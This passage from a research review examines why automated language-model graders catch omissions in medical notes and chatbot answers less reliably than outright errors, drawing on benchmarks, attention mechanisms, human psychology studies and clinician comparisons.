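Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the gap could partly reflect how the researchers planted them. They could check this for commissions using MEDEC, which has physician-labelled errors. On 300 MEDEC texts, the best of the eight designs had an AUC of 0.811, compared with 0.575 for the planted omissions. It caught 51.3% of the MEDEC errors with 10% false alarms.

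The MEDEC texts come without a transcript, so the grader had to recognise the errors from medical knowledge alone, which is a different and probably harder task. Paired discrimination was 0.827 on MEDEC and 0.939 on the planted commissions, which suggests the planted ones were somewhat easy to spot. Using the MEDEC figure instead of the planted one would shrink the gap between commissions and omissions but still leave it at about 0.19.

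The omissions have no such outside check. Fox and colleagues found only one physician-labelled benchmark with a matching task, and all of its notes came from a collection they had already used to build OmissionBench. They call this the main open question about their results. Graders might do better or worse on omissions that independent doctors would call documentation failures.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in finding that ordinary graders fail. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they recommend a grading method of their own design. However, their own production grader was among the weakest they tested, and they have published the prompts and benchmark judgements, so others can repeat the work.

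Other researchers have found similar patterns. DeLucia and colleagues got weak results from graders that checked whether chatbot answers were complete. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Dahlberg and colleagues in which, across three languages, a grader of clinical notes responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications.

The imbalance also appears outside medicine. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys that were supposed to list every acceptable answer, then asked language models to review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some of these detections were luck, because the models also reported errors in keys that had none. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure was too uncertain to rule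 out zero.

### Results that seem to point the other way

Some published results suggest that graders are usually right when they flag an omission. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked four models to reason step by step about hospital records, then used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning for omissions and other faults. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 cases and judged 97.83% of o3's omission flags correct.

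That figure is o3's precision, the share of its flags that were right. It doesn't measure how many omissions o3 missed. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 answers to the bleach question and flags 46 for leaving out the mixing warning, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 97.8%. The grader caught 90% of the omissions if 50 answers left out the warning, but only 15% if 300 did. A grader that flags only the most obvious failures can therefore have the same precision as a thorough one.

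Most of o3's omission flags seem to have been for obvious failures. It found omissions in 87.8% of the reasoning from Me-LLaMA-70B, an open medical model, but in only 1.7% to 3.0% of the reasoning from the other three models. If each model contributed an equal share of the reasoning, about 93% of the omission flags concerned Me-LLaMA. O3 also judged 96.8% of that model's reasoning to be cut short or too thin to support its answer. Finding something missing from such output is much easier than finding one missing allergy in an otherwise good note. The low rates for the other models could mean that they left out very little, or that o3 missed many of their omissions.

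In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding errors in chatbot responses about mental health. A typical omission was a reply to someone thinking of self-harm that suggested talking to a friend but gave no crisis line. Fox and colleagues single this study out as a contrary result because its F1 scores were higher for omissions than for hallucinations (false or invented statements). They attribute this to differences in the task and the measure.

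F1 alone could produce such a reversal, because it rises when the thing to be found is more common. One of the two datasets was a public collection of 994 exchanges, in which 243 responses contained a hallucination and 511 had an omission. A grader that flagged every response without reading it would have an F1 of 0.39 for hallucinations and 0.68 for omissions.

Recall doesn't have this problem, and one of the study's recall results also favours omissions. SAC3, an existing hallucination detector, found 16% of the omissions and none of the hallucinations. But this is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since flagging 16% of responses at random would find about as many omissions. The result is stronger evidence that SAC3 failed to detect hallucinations than that it can detect missing content.

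The method that Hussain and colleagues recommend is, as usual, worse at detecting omissions than hallucinations. They had a language model rate features of each response, such as how much it hedged, and trained conventional classifiers on those ratings. The best classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.717 and 0.849 for hallucinations on the two datasets, but only 0.59 to 0.64 for omissions. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both datasets, which should have made a high F1 easier to reach.

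### Graders do better when a criterion names the content

In all these tests, the grader had to work out what was missing. A rubric often removes that step. If a criterion is "warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners", the grader only has to decide whether the answer gives that warning.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well models judge whether an output meets a criterion. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, with human labels for each. Of these, 1,615 concern long research reports written by AI systems. The other 843 concern coding agents, and the grader has to read a full record of the agent's work, which averages 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words).

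The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a grader marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on research reports with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was best on coding with 89.4%. The human annotators' first answers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as the annotators.

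Omissions are hidden when a grader gives credit for an unmet criterion, and balanced accuracy sets only an upper limit on how often this happens. If Gemini's score on research reports is 94.7%, its two error rates average 5.3% and add up to 10.6%, so it marked at most 10.6% of unmet criteria as met, averaged over the benchmark's four types of criterion. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the limit is 21.2%.

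Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of leading models and found two main kinds. In one, the grader accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. For example, a criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked it as met because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In the other kind, the grader invented requirements, such as particular wording that the criterion did not ask for.

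The usual remedies had mixed effects here too. The researchers tested six models with a strict instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence. The instruction lowered accuracy for four models on research reports. On coding, it raised accuracy for three models by up to 11.8 points and lowered it for the other three by up to 9.2 points. A developer can't assume that a stricter prompt makes a grader more accurate without testing it on that model.

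Voting usually helped a little, mostly within the first three to five votes. But GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points less accurate on coding with nine votes than with one. If a grader is wrong about a criterion more often than it is right, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely.

Asking about several criteria at once reduced accuracy the most. On coding, every model tested became less accurate when it checked four or five criteria in a single call, and one model's accuracy fell by 35 points. This supports making a separate call for each criterion, although the effect on the shorter research reports was small and inconsistent.

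The best models also made mostly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Graders from two companies could therefore catch many errors that a single grader would make, if both check the most important criteria and a person reviews any disagreements.

These results are far better than those on OmissionBench. Gemini's score implies that it recognised at least 89% of the unmet criteria in research reports, with at most 11% false alarms. In medical notes, it caught 45% of the omissions with a similar rate of false alarms. However, some criteria in RuVerBench are unmet because the output contains something wrong rather than because something is missing, and Peng and colleagues removed the ambiguous or unverifiable criteria that real rubrics often include. Gemini also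 had a large reasoning budget on RuVerBench and a minimal one on OmissionBench. Still, graders can clearly recognise that a named item is absent, even in a report thousands of words long.

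## Why is absence harder to detect than presence?

Graders do much better when a criterion names the missing content, which is a clue to why omissions are hard to detect. Researchers have suggested three explanations: language models may have no way to attend to a gap, they may fail to generate what should fill it, or they may do too little computation. More than one could be true, but they predict different results in some experiments.

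### Attention has nothing to match

Almost all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and a closer match gives a higher score. It then converts the scores into weights and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) gives the standard formula:

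weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all the tokens so far)

Attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sentence of the bleach answer is a single token. A query about mixing might score 4 against the mixing warning and 1 against each of the sentences on dilution, gloves and rinsing. The warning then gets 87% of the weight. If the answer omits the warning, the other three sentences each get a third of it. Attention then returns a blend of dilution, gloves and rinsing, with no direct signal that nothing matched.

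Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *AbsenceBench* after finding that models did badly at a task a simple program could do. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the edited text and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 87.3% on poems and 95.4% on numbers but only 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40%.

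Three of the models also had to find added lines instead of deleted ones. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, compared with 29.0% to 73.5% when lines were missing. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or a program. Lines from similar poems would have been a fairer test.

To test the attention explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker in each gap to give attention something to match. The table shows each model's average F1 across the three kinds of text.

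| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps not marked | 66.9% | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Gaps marked with a row of underscores | 81.3% | 54.5% | 46.5% |
| Gaps marked "missing line" | 83.3% | 62.1% | 52.1% |

Averaged over both markers, F1 rose by 35.7% of its original value. (Llama and GPT-4.1-mini have identical code scores under each marker, which may be a copying error.) The increase fits the attention explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty. Two of the models still did poorly with every gap marked, so noticing the gaps can't have been their only problem.

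Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that frequent deletions often remove several lines in a row, which a model can copy out as one passage, while scattered deletions keep interrupting the model. But F1 also tends to rise when the target is more common, so the measure could produce some of this effect.

### Later evidence on attention

If attention couldn't handle gaps at all, newer transformers would struggle with AbsenceBench too, but there are few newer scores. In June 2026, the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked models from the original paper at the top. However, *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, had AI agents rebuild the test and run it on Claude 4 Sonnet, a slightly later model.

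Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, up from 73.5% and 91.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. These figures may be too high, because the final run involved repeating parts of the test and an earlier run had scored lower. But they are still hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit of transformers, since the newer model is presumably one too. On code, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 23.4% in one rebuilt version of the test and 44.7% in another, which suggests that code scores depend heavily on the test's implementation.

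A mathematical proof also gives reason to doubt a fundamental limit. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with a single attention layer can read some items from a fixed set and name the ones it has not seen, like finding the empty squares in noughts and crosses. Each item in the input lowers its own score in the output, so the missing items end up with the highest scores without needing a key for the gap.

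This method gets weaker as the input grows, because attention averages over the whole input. If the model separates missing items from present ones by a margin of at least C for inputs of one or two items, then under the theorem's conditions the guaranteed margin for s items is 2C/s. With 20 items, that is a tenth of C. A long text could therefore make omissions harder to detect without making them undetectable. The AbsenceBench results fit this only partly. Longer poems were clearly harder than short ones, but length had little effect on the code scores, which were the lowest.

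Trained models also develop internal signals of absence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that the word "twitter" suppresses by drawing attention away from another word, so when the feature is active, that is some evidence that "twitter" is absent. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found attention heads in image generators whose activity indicates whether a requested object is missing from the picture.

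A signal inside a model doesn't always affect its answer. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identified neurons in models that answer questions about images. These neurons respond strongly when a question mentions something the image doesn't show, yet the models gave a low probability to the answer "No". In both studies of images, the prompt or question named the missing thing. The studies are therefore evidence that models can represent the absence of a named item, but not that models can detect an omission nobody has mentioned.

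### The grader has to think of what is missing

A reviewer has to think of a missing item before checking whether it belongs. In the answer-key test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used 240 keys, each listing words that share a meaning. They made one copy of each key with two wrong words added and another with two correct words removed. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, to correct the keys.

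The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored 37.5%, but it added an average of 5.46 unsupported words to each key that was already complete, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms, since the database behind the keys is incomplete.

Chen and colleagues also argue that even a reviewer with perfect judgement can't confirm that a list is complete by checking only the items on it. Suppose an answer about bleach covers dilution, contact time, gloves and rinsing. The reviewer will find all four points correct whether they are all a good answer needs or it also needs a warning about mixing. The reviewer can tell these cases apart only by thinking to ask about mixing.

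A reviewer, whether a person or a model, may happen to notice that a warning is missing but can't prove that nothing else is. Knowing that a good answer has five points would show that a four-point answer is missing one, but not which one.

Review can make lists more accurate without making them more complete if reviewers mostly remove wrong items and leave omissions unfixed in every round. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, Chen and colleagues found that omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the answer keys by about ten to one. That figure relies on automated judgements, and the researchers didn't have a comparison system without the review stage.

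The argument can't explain the results on AbsenceBench or OmissionBench, because the original text or the transcript contains everything that could be missing. A grader could in principle go through it line by line, so the explanation would have to be that graders don't do this unless something makes them.

Other results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this is part of the problem. They gave the Qwen models short lists of numbers and a rule such as "divisible by 3". When the models judged one number at a time, their F1 was between 0.94 and 1.00. When they had to list every number that fitted the rule at once, it fell to between 0.66 and 0.79. The models made these mistakes even though they were given every candidate and could almost always classify each one correctly on its own.

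Showing a reviewer all the candidates doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, GPT-5.1 saw all 15 candidate words and reviewed answer keys for a rule that a program could check, such as "contains a double letter". It caught 94.3% of wrongly included words and 63.6% of missing ones. But it also removed words from 64.0% of the correct keys and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the matching catch rates gives the 30 and 9 percentage points reported earlier.

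That subtraction is probably too harsh. The false-alarm figure counts any unnecessary addition, while the detection figure requires the reviewer to name a word that the researchers removed, which is less likely to happen by chance. The remaining gap is therefore worth taking seriously, but its size is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues also warn that their largest ratios come from a single model reviewing without extra information, and that better-resourced review could narrow the gap.

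Asking a model to try again may not produce the missing candidates. Chen and colleagues sampled ten lists from each Qwen model and combined them, but the combined lists contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers.

Models have a similar difficulty when no one has deleted anything. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) gave models planning tasks that were impossible to complete. GPT-5 was much better at recognising tasks with conflicting requirements than tasks that lacked necessary information. A model can find a conflict by comparing two statements in the task, but to find missing information it has to work out what the plan needs.

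### More reasoning helps, but the gap remains

Most of the OmissionBench graders answered with reasoning switched off, so they may have had too little computation to find what was missing. Fox and colleagues tested this on their 151 reserved pairs, keeping each prompt the same and changing only how much the model could reason and write. The table gives paired discrimination on omissions.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
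|---|---|---|
| Checks faithfulness and completeness, gives one score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The winner of the earlier GEPA search | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| The best handwritten prompt | 0.635 | 0.649 |

The first prompt reached 0.641 with a medium amount of reasoning, so more computation seems to help steadily. The GEPA prompt, which has the model list the transcript's facts and check each one, gained slightly more than the plain prompt, as expected if reasoning helps by giving the model room to produce candidates. But the difference is small, and the handwritten prompt gained almost nothing.

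More reasoning also improved paired discrimination on commissions for every prompt, so the gap didn't close. Fox and colleagues conclude that it widened, but the test had only 20 commission pairs, so the size of the change is uncertain. Discrimination on restated facts stayed near chance, at 0.495 to 0.546, perhaps because a grader that finds the fact elsewhere in the note has little reason to lower the score.

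The gains on AbsenceBench were smaller. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.6% to 71.2%. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per question, nearly three times the average document's length. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were copying out the original as they looked for gaps. Copying might work for a missing line of a poem, but a grader can't copy out an ideal answer about bleach unless it already knows what the answer should contain.

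Reasoning can remove the problem when there is a clear rule to apply. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list every word that satisfied a rule like the one about double letters. Its F1 was 0.673 without reasoning and 0.976 with low reasoning, close to the 0.984 it scored when judging the words individually. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.881 to 0.964.

The results were less consistent when the models had to write tests for a program, where no rule generates the full set of acceptable solutions. Reasoning reduced Opus's gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.274 to 0.096, but it didn't reduce GPT-5.1's. These experiments measure how well models write answer keys and tests rather than how well they review them, but the results suggest that extra computation helps most when the model has a known set of candidates to work through.

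### Which experiment would decide between them?

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the gap between omissions and commissions.

| Change to the test | Attention | Thinking of candidates | Too little computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the missing item | Gap remains, since the item still has no key | Gap mostly closes | Gap narrows, since there is less to work out |
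| Allow more reasoning | Little change | Gap narrows if the model uses it to list candidates | Gap closes |
| Use a model without standard attention | Gap narrows | Little change | Little change |

Existing results favour the explanation based on candidates, at least for open questions such as "is anything missing?". On RuVerBench, where each criterion named what to look for, the best graders recognised most unmet criteria. Computation alone is a less convincing explanation, because Fox and colleagues found that separate closed checks beat a single overall score even when the grader giving that score had a list of facts and a high reasoning budget. Attention could still contribute, since most of the evidence comes from models with the same basic design.

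A study of a different problem shows how researchers could test attention directly. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examined why models answer multiple-choice questions less accurately when the background text comes after the options rather than before. It compared ordinary transformers with models built in other ways. FalconMamba-7B, which doesn't use standard attention, still had the problem, while Dream, which can read in both directions within a block of text, had almost none of it. This suggested that the cause was reading from left to right rather than the attention formula.

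The order of the prompt might also affect how well models detect omissions. On AbsenceBench, three models scored 6 to 13 percentage points lower on poems when the instructions came after the two texts instead of before. A model that processes its input from left to right can't use later instructions when it first processes the texts.

The deciding experiment would use the same set of planted omissions and commissions with several kinds of model: an ordinary transformer, one without standard attention, and one that reads in both directions. Each would grade the outputs in three ways:

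- answering an open question about whether anything is wrong or missing
- answering the same question with a list of everything the output should contain
- running a separate closed check on each item in that list

A fair comparison would give each method the same total computation, both with and without reasoning, because separate checks might otherwise do better just by using more calls. The planted errors of commission would have to resemble the surrounding text, unlike lines from Harry Potter in a poem. Error-free versions of the same outputs would show whether a method had only made the grader flag more outputs.

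If the gap closed only with the list or the separate checks, regardless of model type, the main problem would be thinking of candidates or working through them. If it closed with enough reasoning even on the open question, limited computation would be the better explanation. If it narrowed only in models without standard attention, that would support Fu and colleagues' original explanation. If it changed only in the model that reads in both directions, that would suggest reading order was the cause.

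The hardest part would be finding comparable models. Small versions of Mamba, a design without standard attention, scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions, so their results couldn't show whether the design made a difference. Models that differ in design usually differ in training data too, so the researchers would ideally train their own models on the same text.

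## How do automated graders differ from human ones?

People share part of language models' difficulty with omissions, because they also learn less easily from what is absent than from what is present. But when researchers compare automated graders with clinicians, the two often disagree about what is missing and how much it matters.

### People also find absence harder

People find it harder to learn a rule based on something being absent than one based on something being present, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In a 1980 experiment by Newman, Wolff and Hearst, people looked at cards showing several symbols and had to work out what made a card "good". They needed an average of 17.8 trials to find the rule when the good cards were those with a triangle, and 62.9 when the good cards were those without one.

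One possible reason is that absence usually carries less information than presence. In most animal experiments, the distinguishing symbol is also absent during the breaks between trials, when no food arrives, so its absence is a poor predictor of food. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed the breaks. Their pigeons pecked at a disc that stayed green throughout each session. For some birds, food became available when a small white square appeared on the disc, and for others when it disappeared, so the two signals were equally informative. In one version of the test, all seven birds in the first group could reliably tell the two displays apart by the fourth day, but only one of seven in the second group could, so unequal information can't be the whole explanation.

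Vision has a similar asymmetry. Treisman and Souther found that people pick out a circle with a line through it equally fast no matter how many plain circles surround it. Finding a plain circle among circles with lines takes longer with each circle added, as if people had to check them one at a time.

People also give absent evidence too little weight when someone points it out to them. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments with 126 people, reported in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*. They told people how often each letter appeared in each of two decks of cards. They then showed a card, listed the letters on it and the letters missing from it, and asked which deck it probably came from.

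Suppose the letter B is on 60% of the cards in deck 1 and 40% of those in deck 2, while C is on 80% and 40%. A card drawn from one of the decks has a B but no C. The B favours deck 1 by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The missing C favours deck 2 by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. If the letters are independent within each deck and the decks were equally likely at the start, the card is twice as likely to have come from deck 2. Someone who considers only the B will choose deck 1.

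In the real problems, the present and absent letters also pointed to different decks, and people mostly followed the present ones. They did this even when the tables showed how often each letter was absent, so they didn't have to subtract.

Doctors may judge absent evidence better in their own field. Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier study that tested this directly, and its physicians did not significantly underestimate the diagnostic value of absent symptoms. Its researchers were cautious about this result because an absent symptom may often have coincided with a present one that the physicians used instead.

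### A rubric resembles a pruned fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

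Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. If they had noticed the omission, they would have counted those failures under "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, and those of a repeat with professional mechanics.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if nothing were overlooked | "Other" as estimated |
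|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only 16% of the removed failures into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

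Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In their data, expertise helped a little more than this description suggests. The mechanics moved 41% of the removed failures into "other", more than twice the share that students moved with the same tree. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of the removed failures.

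A rubric with missing criteria is like a pruned tree. Suppose a bleach rubric covers dilution, contact time, gloves and rinsing, and ends with a criterion for "anything else the user needs to know". A grader who reacts as the students did will focus mostly on the four named points and hardly mark down an answer that omits the warning about mixing bleach with other cleaners. Many rubrics are worse than the tree because they have no "other" criterion, so a grader who notices the missing warning has nowhere to record it.

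In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. If the same applies to grading, a short rubric could hide a particular fault and also make the whole answer seem safer.

The analogy is limited because the students were estimating frequencies, not grading. It also isn't clear why they overlooked so much. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. For rubrics, these might mean that the missing item doesn't come to mind, that it seems to fit under a remaining criterion, or that the grader trusts the rubric's author to have listed everything important. Warning graders that a rubric is incomplete might help with misplaced trust, but it wouldn't help a grader who can't think of the missing item.

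### Do doctors miss omissions more often than errors?

In the most direct evidence, people caught omissions about as often as objective errors, although these experiments suggest that human graders, like automated ones, should catch fewer omissions than commissions. The evidence comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, separate from their audit of AI scribes, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues infer that people don't miss omissions more than other errors, whereas automated graders do. They call the comparison indicative only, because the task and texts differed from their own.

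The rates could also be similar because physicians sent some drafts without reading them. Suppose a busy physician reads three drafts in ten carefully, catches every mistake in those, and sends the rest unread. That physician will catch about 30% of omissions and 30% of errors, even if one kind is harder to spot. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the two rates among drafts that physicians had read in full.

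Alternatively, expertise might remove the asymmetry. A physician who has answered hundreds of similar messages knows roughly what the reply should contain and can compare the draft with that, so they might notice a missing warning as quickly as a wrong dose. The physicians who gave proper weight to absent symptoms fit this explanation, but the mechanics, who also knew their subject, overlooked most of what was missing from the fault tree.

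A human detection rate also depends heavily on what information the reviewer has. A doctor signing a scribe's note has only a memory of the visit. An auditor with the transcript and a list of key facts can look for each fact in turn. Someone reviewing advice to a stranger has no source and must rely on general knowledge. The same person could do well at the auditor's task and badly at the other two, so a single figure for "human performance" would be misleading. Any comparison of human and automated graders should give both the same documents and instructions and report false alarms for both.

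### Three rubrics, three graders and two sets of answers

DeLucia and colleagues compared automated graders with clinicians on whether chatbot answers to medical questions were complete. They tried three kinds of rubric:

- a three-level scale, on which the grader decides whether the answer has an omission of great, little or no clinical significance
- a five-level scale based on how much harm the omissions could do
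- a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question, scored by the share the answer meets

They also tested versions of the two scales with graded examples and an instruction to search actively for missing information. The graders were Llama 3.3-70B, a general-purpose open model; OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model with extra biomedical training; and GPT-5 Mini. All three are much less capable than current models.

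The answers came from MedExpert and HealthBench. In MedExpert, clinicians had listed the omissions in 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. The HealthBench answers came from 1,281 conversations with members of the public. The table shows the AUC of each combination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures in italics come from a circular comparison.

| Rubric | HealthBench: Llama | HealthBench: OpenBioLLM | HealthBench: GPT-5 Mini | MedExpert: Llama | MedExpert: OpenBioLLM | MedExpert: GPT-5 Mini |
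|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Three levels, with examples | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Five levels | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Five levels, with examples | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Checklist | *0.91* | *0.85* | *0.93* | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Apart from the circular results, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The best combination, GPT-5 Mini with five levels on HealthBench, caught 68% of the incomplete answers but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 37% of the complete ones. OpenBioLLM was usually no better than Llama, despite its biomedical training.

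Such a grader would have been about as good as random selection at choosing which answers a hospital's clinicians should read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers.

Some graders look much better when judged only by their detection rates. On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini with a checklist had a detection rate of 100%, but only because it flagged practically every answer. Adding examples to the three-level scale raised Llama's detection rate on HealthBench from 4% to 47%, but also raised its false alarm rate from roughly 1% to 28%. DeLucia and colleagues describe the effect of examples as a threshold shift, which is fair on average, since AUC rose by an average of only about 0.02 across the 12 comparisons. But individual results varied more. With the three-level scale, Llama's AUC rose by 0.10 on HealthBench, and GPT-5 Mini's fell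 by 0.06.

### Why the best results are circular

The high checklist results come from how DeLucia and colleagues decided which HealthBench answers were complete. The dataset doesn't include a clinician's verdict on each answer, so they had GPT-4.1 check the answers against the physicians' criteria. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria.

The checklist graders then checked the same answers against the same criteria. Their high AUC therefore shows that they usually agreed with GPT-4.1 about which criteria an answer met, not that they would agree with a clinician about whether the answer was complete. If the physician who wrote a bleach rubric forgot the mixing warning, GPT-4.1 would call an answer without that warning complete, and the checklist grader would be scored as correct for agreeing.

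DeLucia and colleagues exclude these results from their conclusions for this reason. A milder form of the problem affects the rest of the HealthBench results, because GPT-4.1 also supplied those verdicts. MedExpert is the cleaner test because clinicians read the answers and listed what was missing. No grader exceeded 0.56 on MedExpert.

On HealthBench, physicians wrote the checklist criteria, and the graders applied them consistently. On MedExpert, the graders had to write their own criteria, with two similar HealthBench questions as a guide, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. The two collections differ in other ways, but the drop fits the earlier evidence that graders are much better at checking for a named item than at thinking of one.

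### The same verdict for different reasons

An automated grader can correctly judge an answer incomplete but misidentify what is missing. In one of DeLucia and colleagues' examples, someone asks about lifting weights during pregnancy. A clinician marked the answer down because it didn't say to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen. The automated grader marked it down because it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, which can make exercise unsafe. A system that revised the answer using the automated grader's comments would add a paragraph on pre-eclampsia but still omit the advice the clinician wanted.

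When the automated grader and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the grader's explanation fully covered the clinician's concern in 24.6% of cases and partly covered it in 45.2%. In the other 30.2%, their reasons were entirely different. The measure doesn't penalize graders for listing extra omissions, so a grader that named the clinician's omission along with ten others still counted as a full match.

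These percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5 Mini, itself one of the graders, decided whether the reasons matched, using a few examples that two of the researchers had labelled. The totals may also still include the circular condition. The researchers classified 27,135 judgements in this part of the study, but the conditions they meant to keep could have produced at most 23,472.

The study also doesn't report how often two clinicians give the same reasons. Two experts who independently listed what the pregnancy answer lacked might also mention different things. The 24.6% figure therefore shows that a shared verdict is poor evidence of shared reasoning, but not that automated graders reason less like a clinician than another clinician would.

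DeLucia and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. When the grader flagged an answer that the clinician accepted (a false alarm), 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric, involved a gap that the clinician considered inessential. This share was highest with checklists. Another common cause was that the grader expected the detail a doctor would need in an answer meant for a patient. On the three-level scale, adding graded examples raised this cause from 15.4% to 34.4% of false alarms.

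When the grader accepted an answer that the clinician considered incomplete, it usually did not mention the omission. Such cases made up 77.0% of the misses with the three-level scale. Adding examples cut that share to 49.9%, but the share in which the grader mentioned the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage points, almost exactly offsetting the drop. With examples, the graders mentioned omissions more often but did not treat them as more serious, much as the people in the card experiments knew which letters were absent but gave them little weight.

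### Can human grades serve as the truth?

All these comparisons treat the clinician as correct, but clinicians disagree with each other, as the two physicians who scored IatroBench answers did. Written standards help them agree. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team used the team's severity rubric to grade 20 findings from real scribe notes. Sixteen grades matched the existing ones exactly, and the other four were one level away. The outside clinician who tried the rubric graded different findings, and the two clinicians' grades differed from the existing ones in opposite directions, so their results don't show how closely they would agree with each other.

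Mistakes in the human grades make a good automated grader look worse. Suppose half of a set of answers are truly incomplete and clinicians mislabel a random 20% of all answers. Even a perfect grader would then have a measured AUC of 0.80, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.74. The general formula, where *e* is the share of wrong labels, is:

measured AUC = true AUC × (1 − 2*e*) + *e*

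Label errors of this kind alone can't explain the MedExpert results. A perfect grader would have a measured AUC of 0.56 only if clinicians mislabeled 44% of the answers, which is close to labeling at random. If 20% of the labels were wrong, a measured AUC of 0.56 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.60, which is still poor.

Random mistakes are also easier to deal with than shared ones. If clinicians consistently ignore gaps that a patient would care about, adding more clinicians will make the labels more stable without correcting them. The human grades treated as the truth then represent only one professional standard, and a grader that disagrees with them might be wrong or might be applying a different standard.

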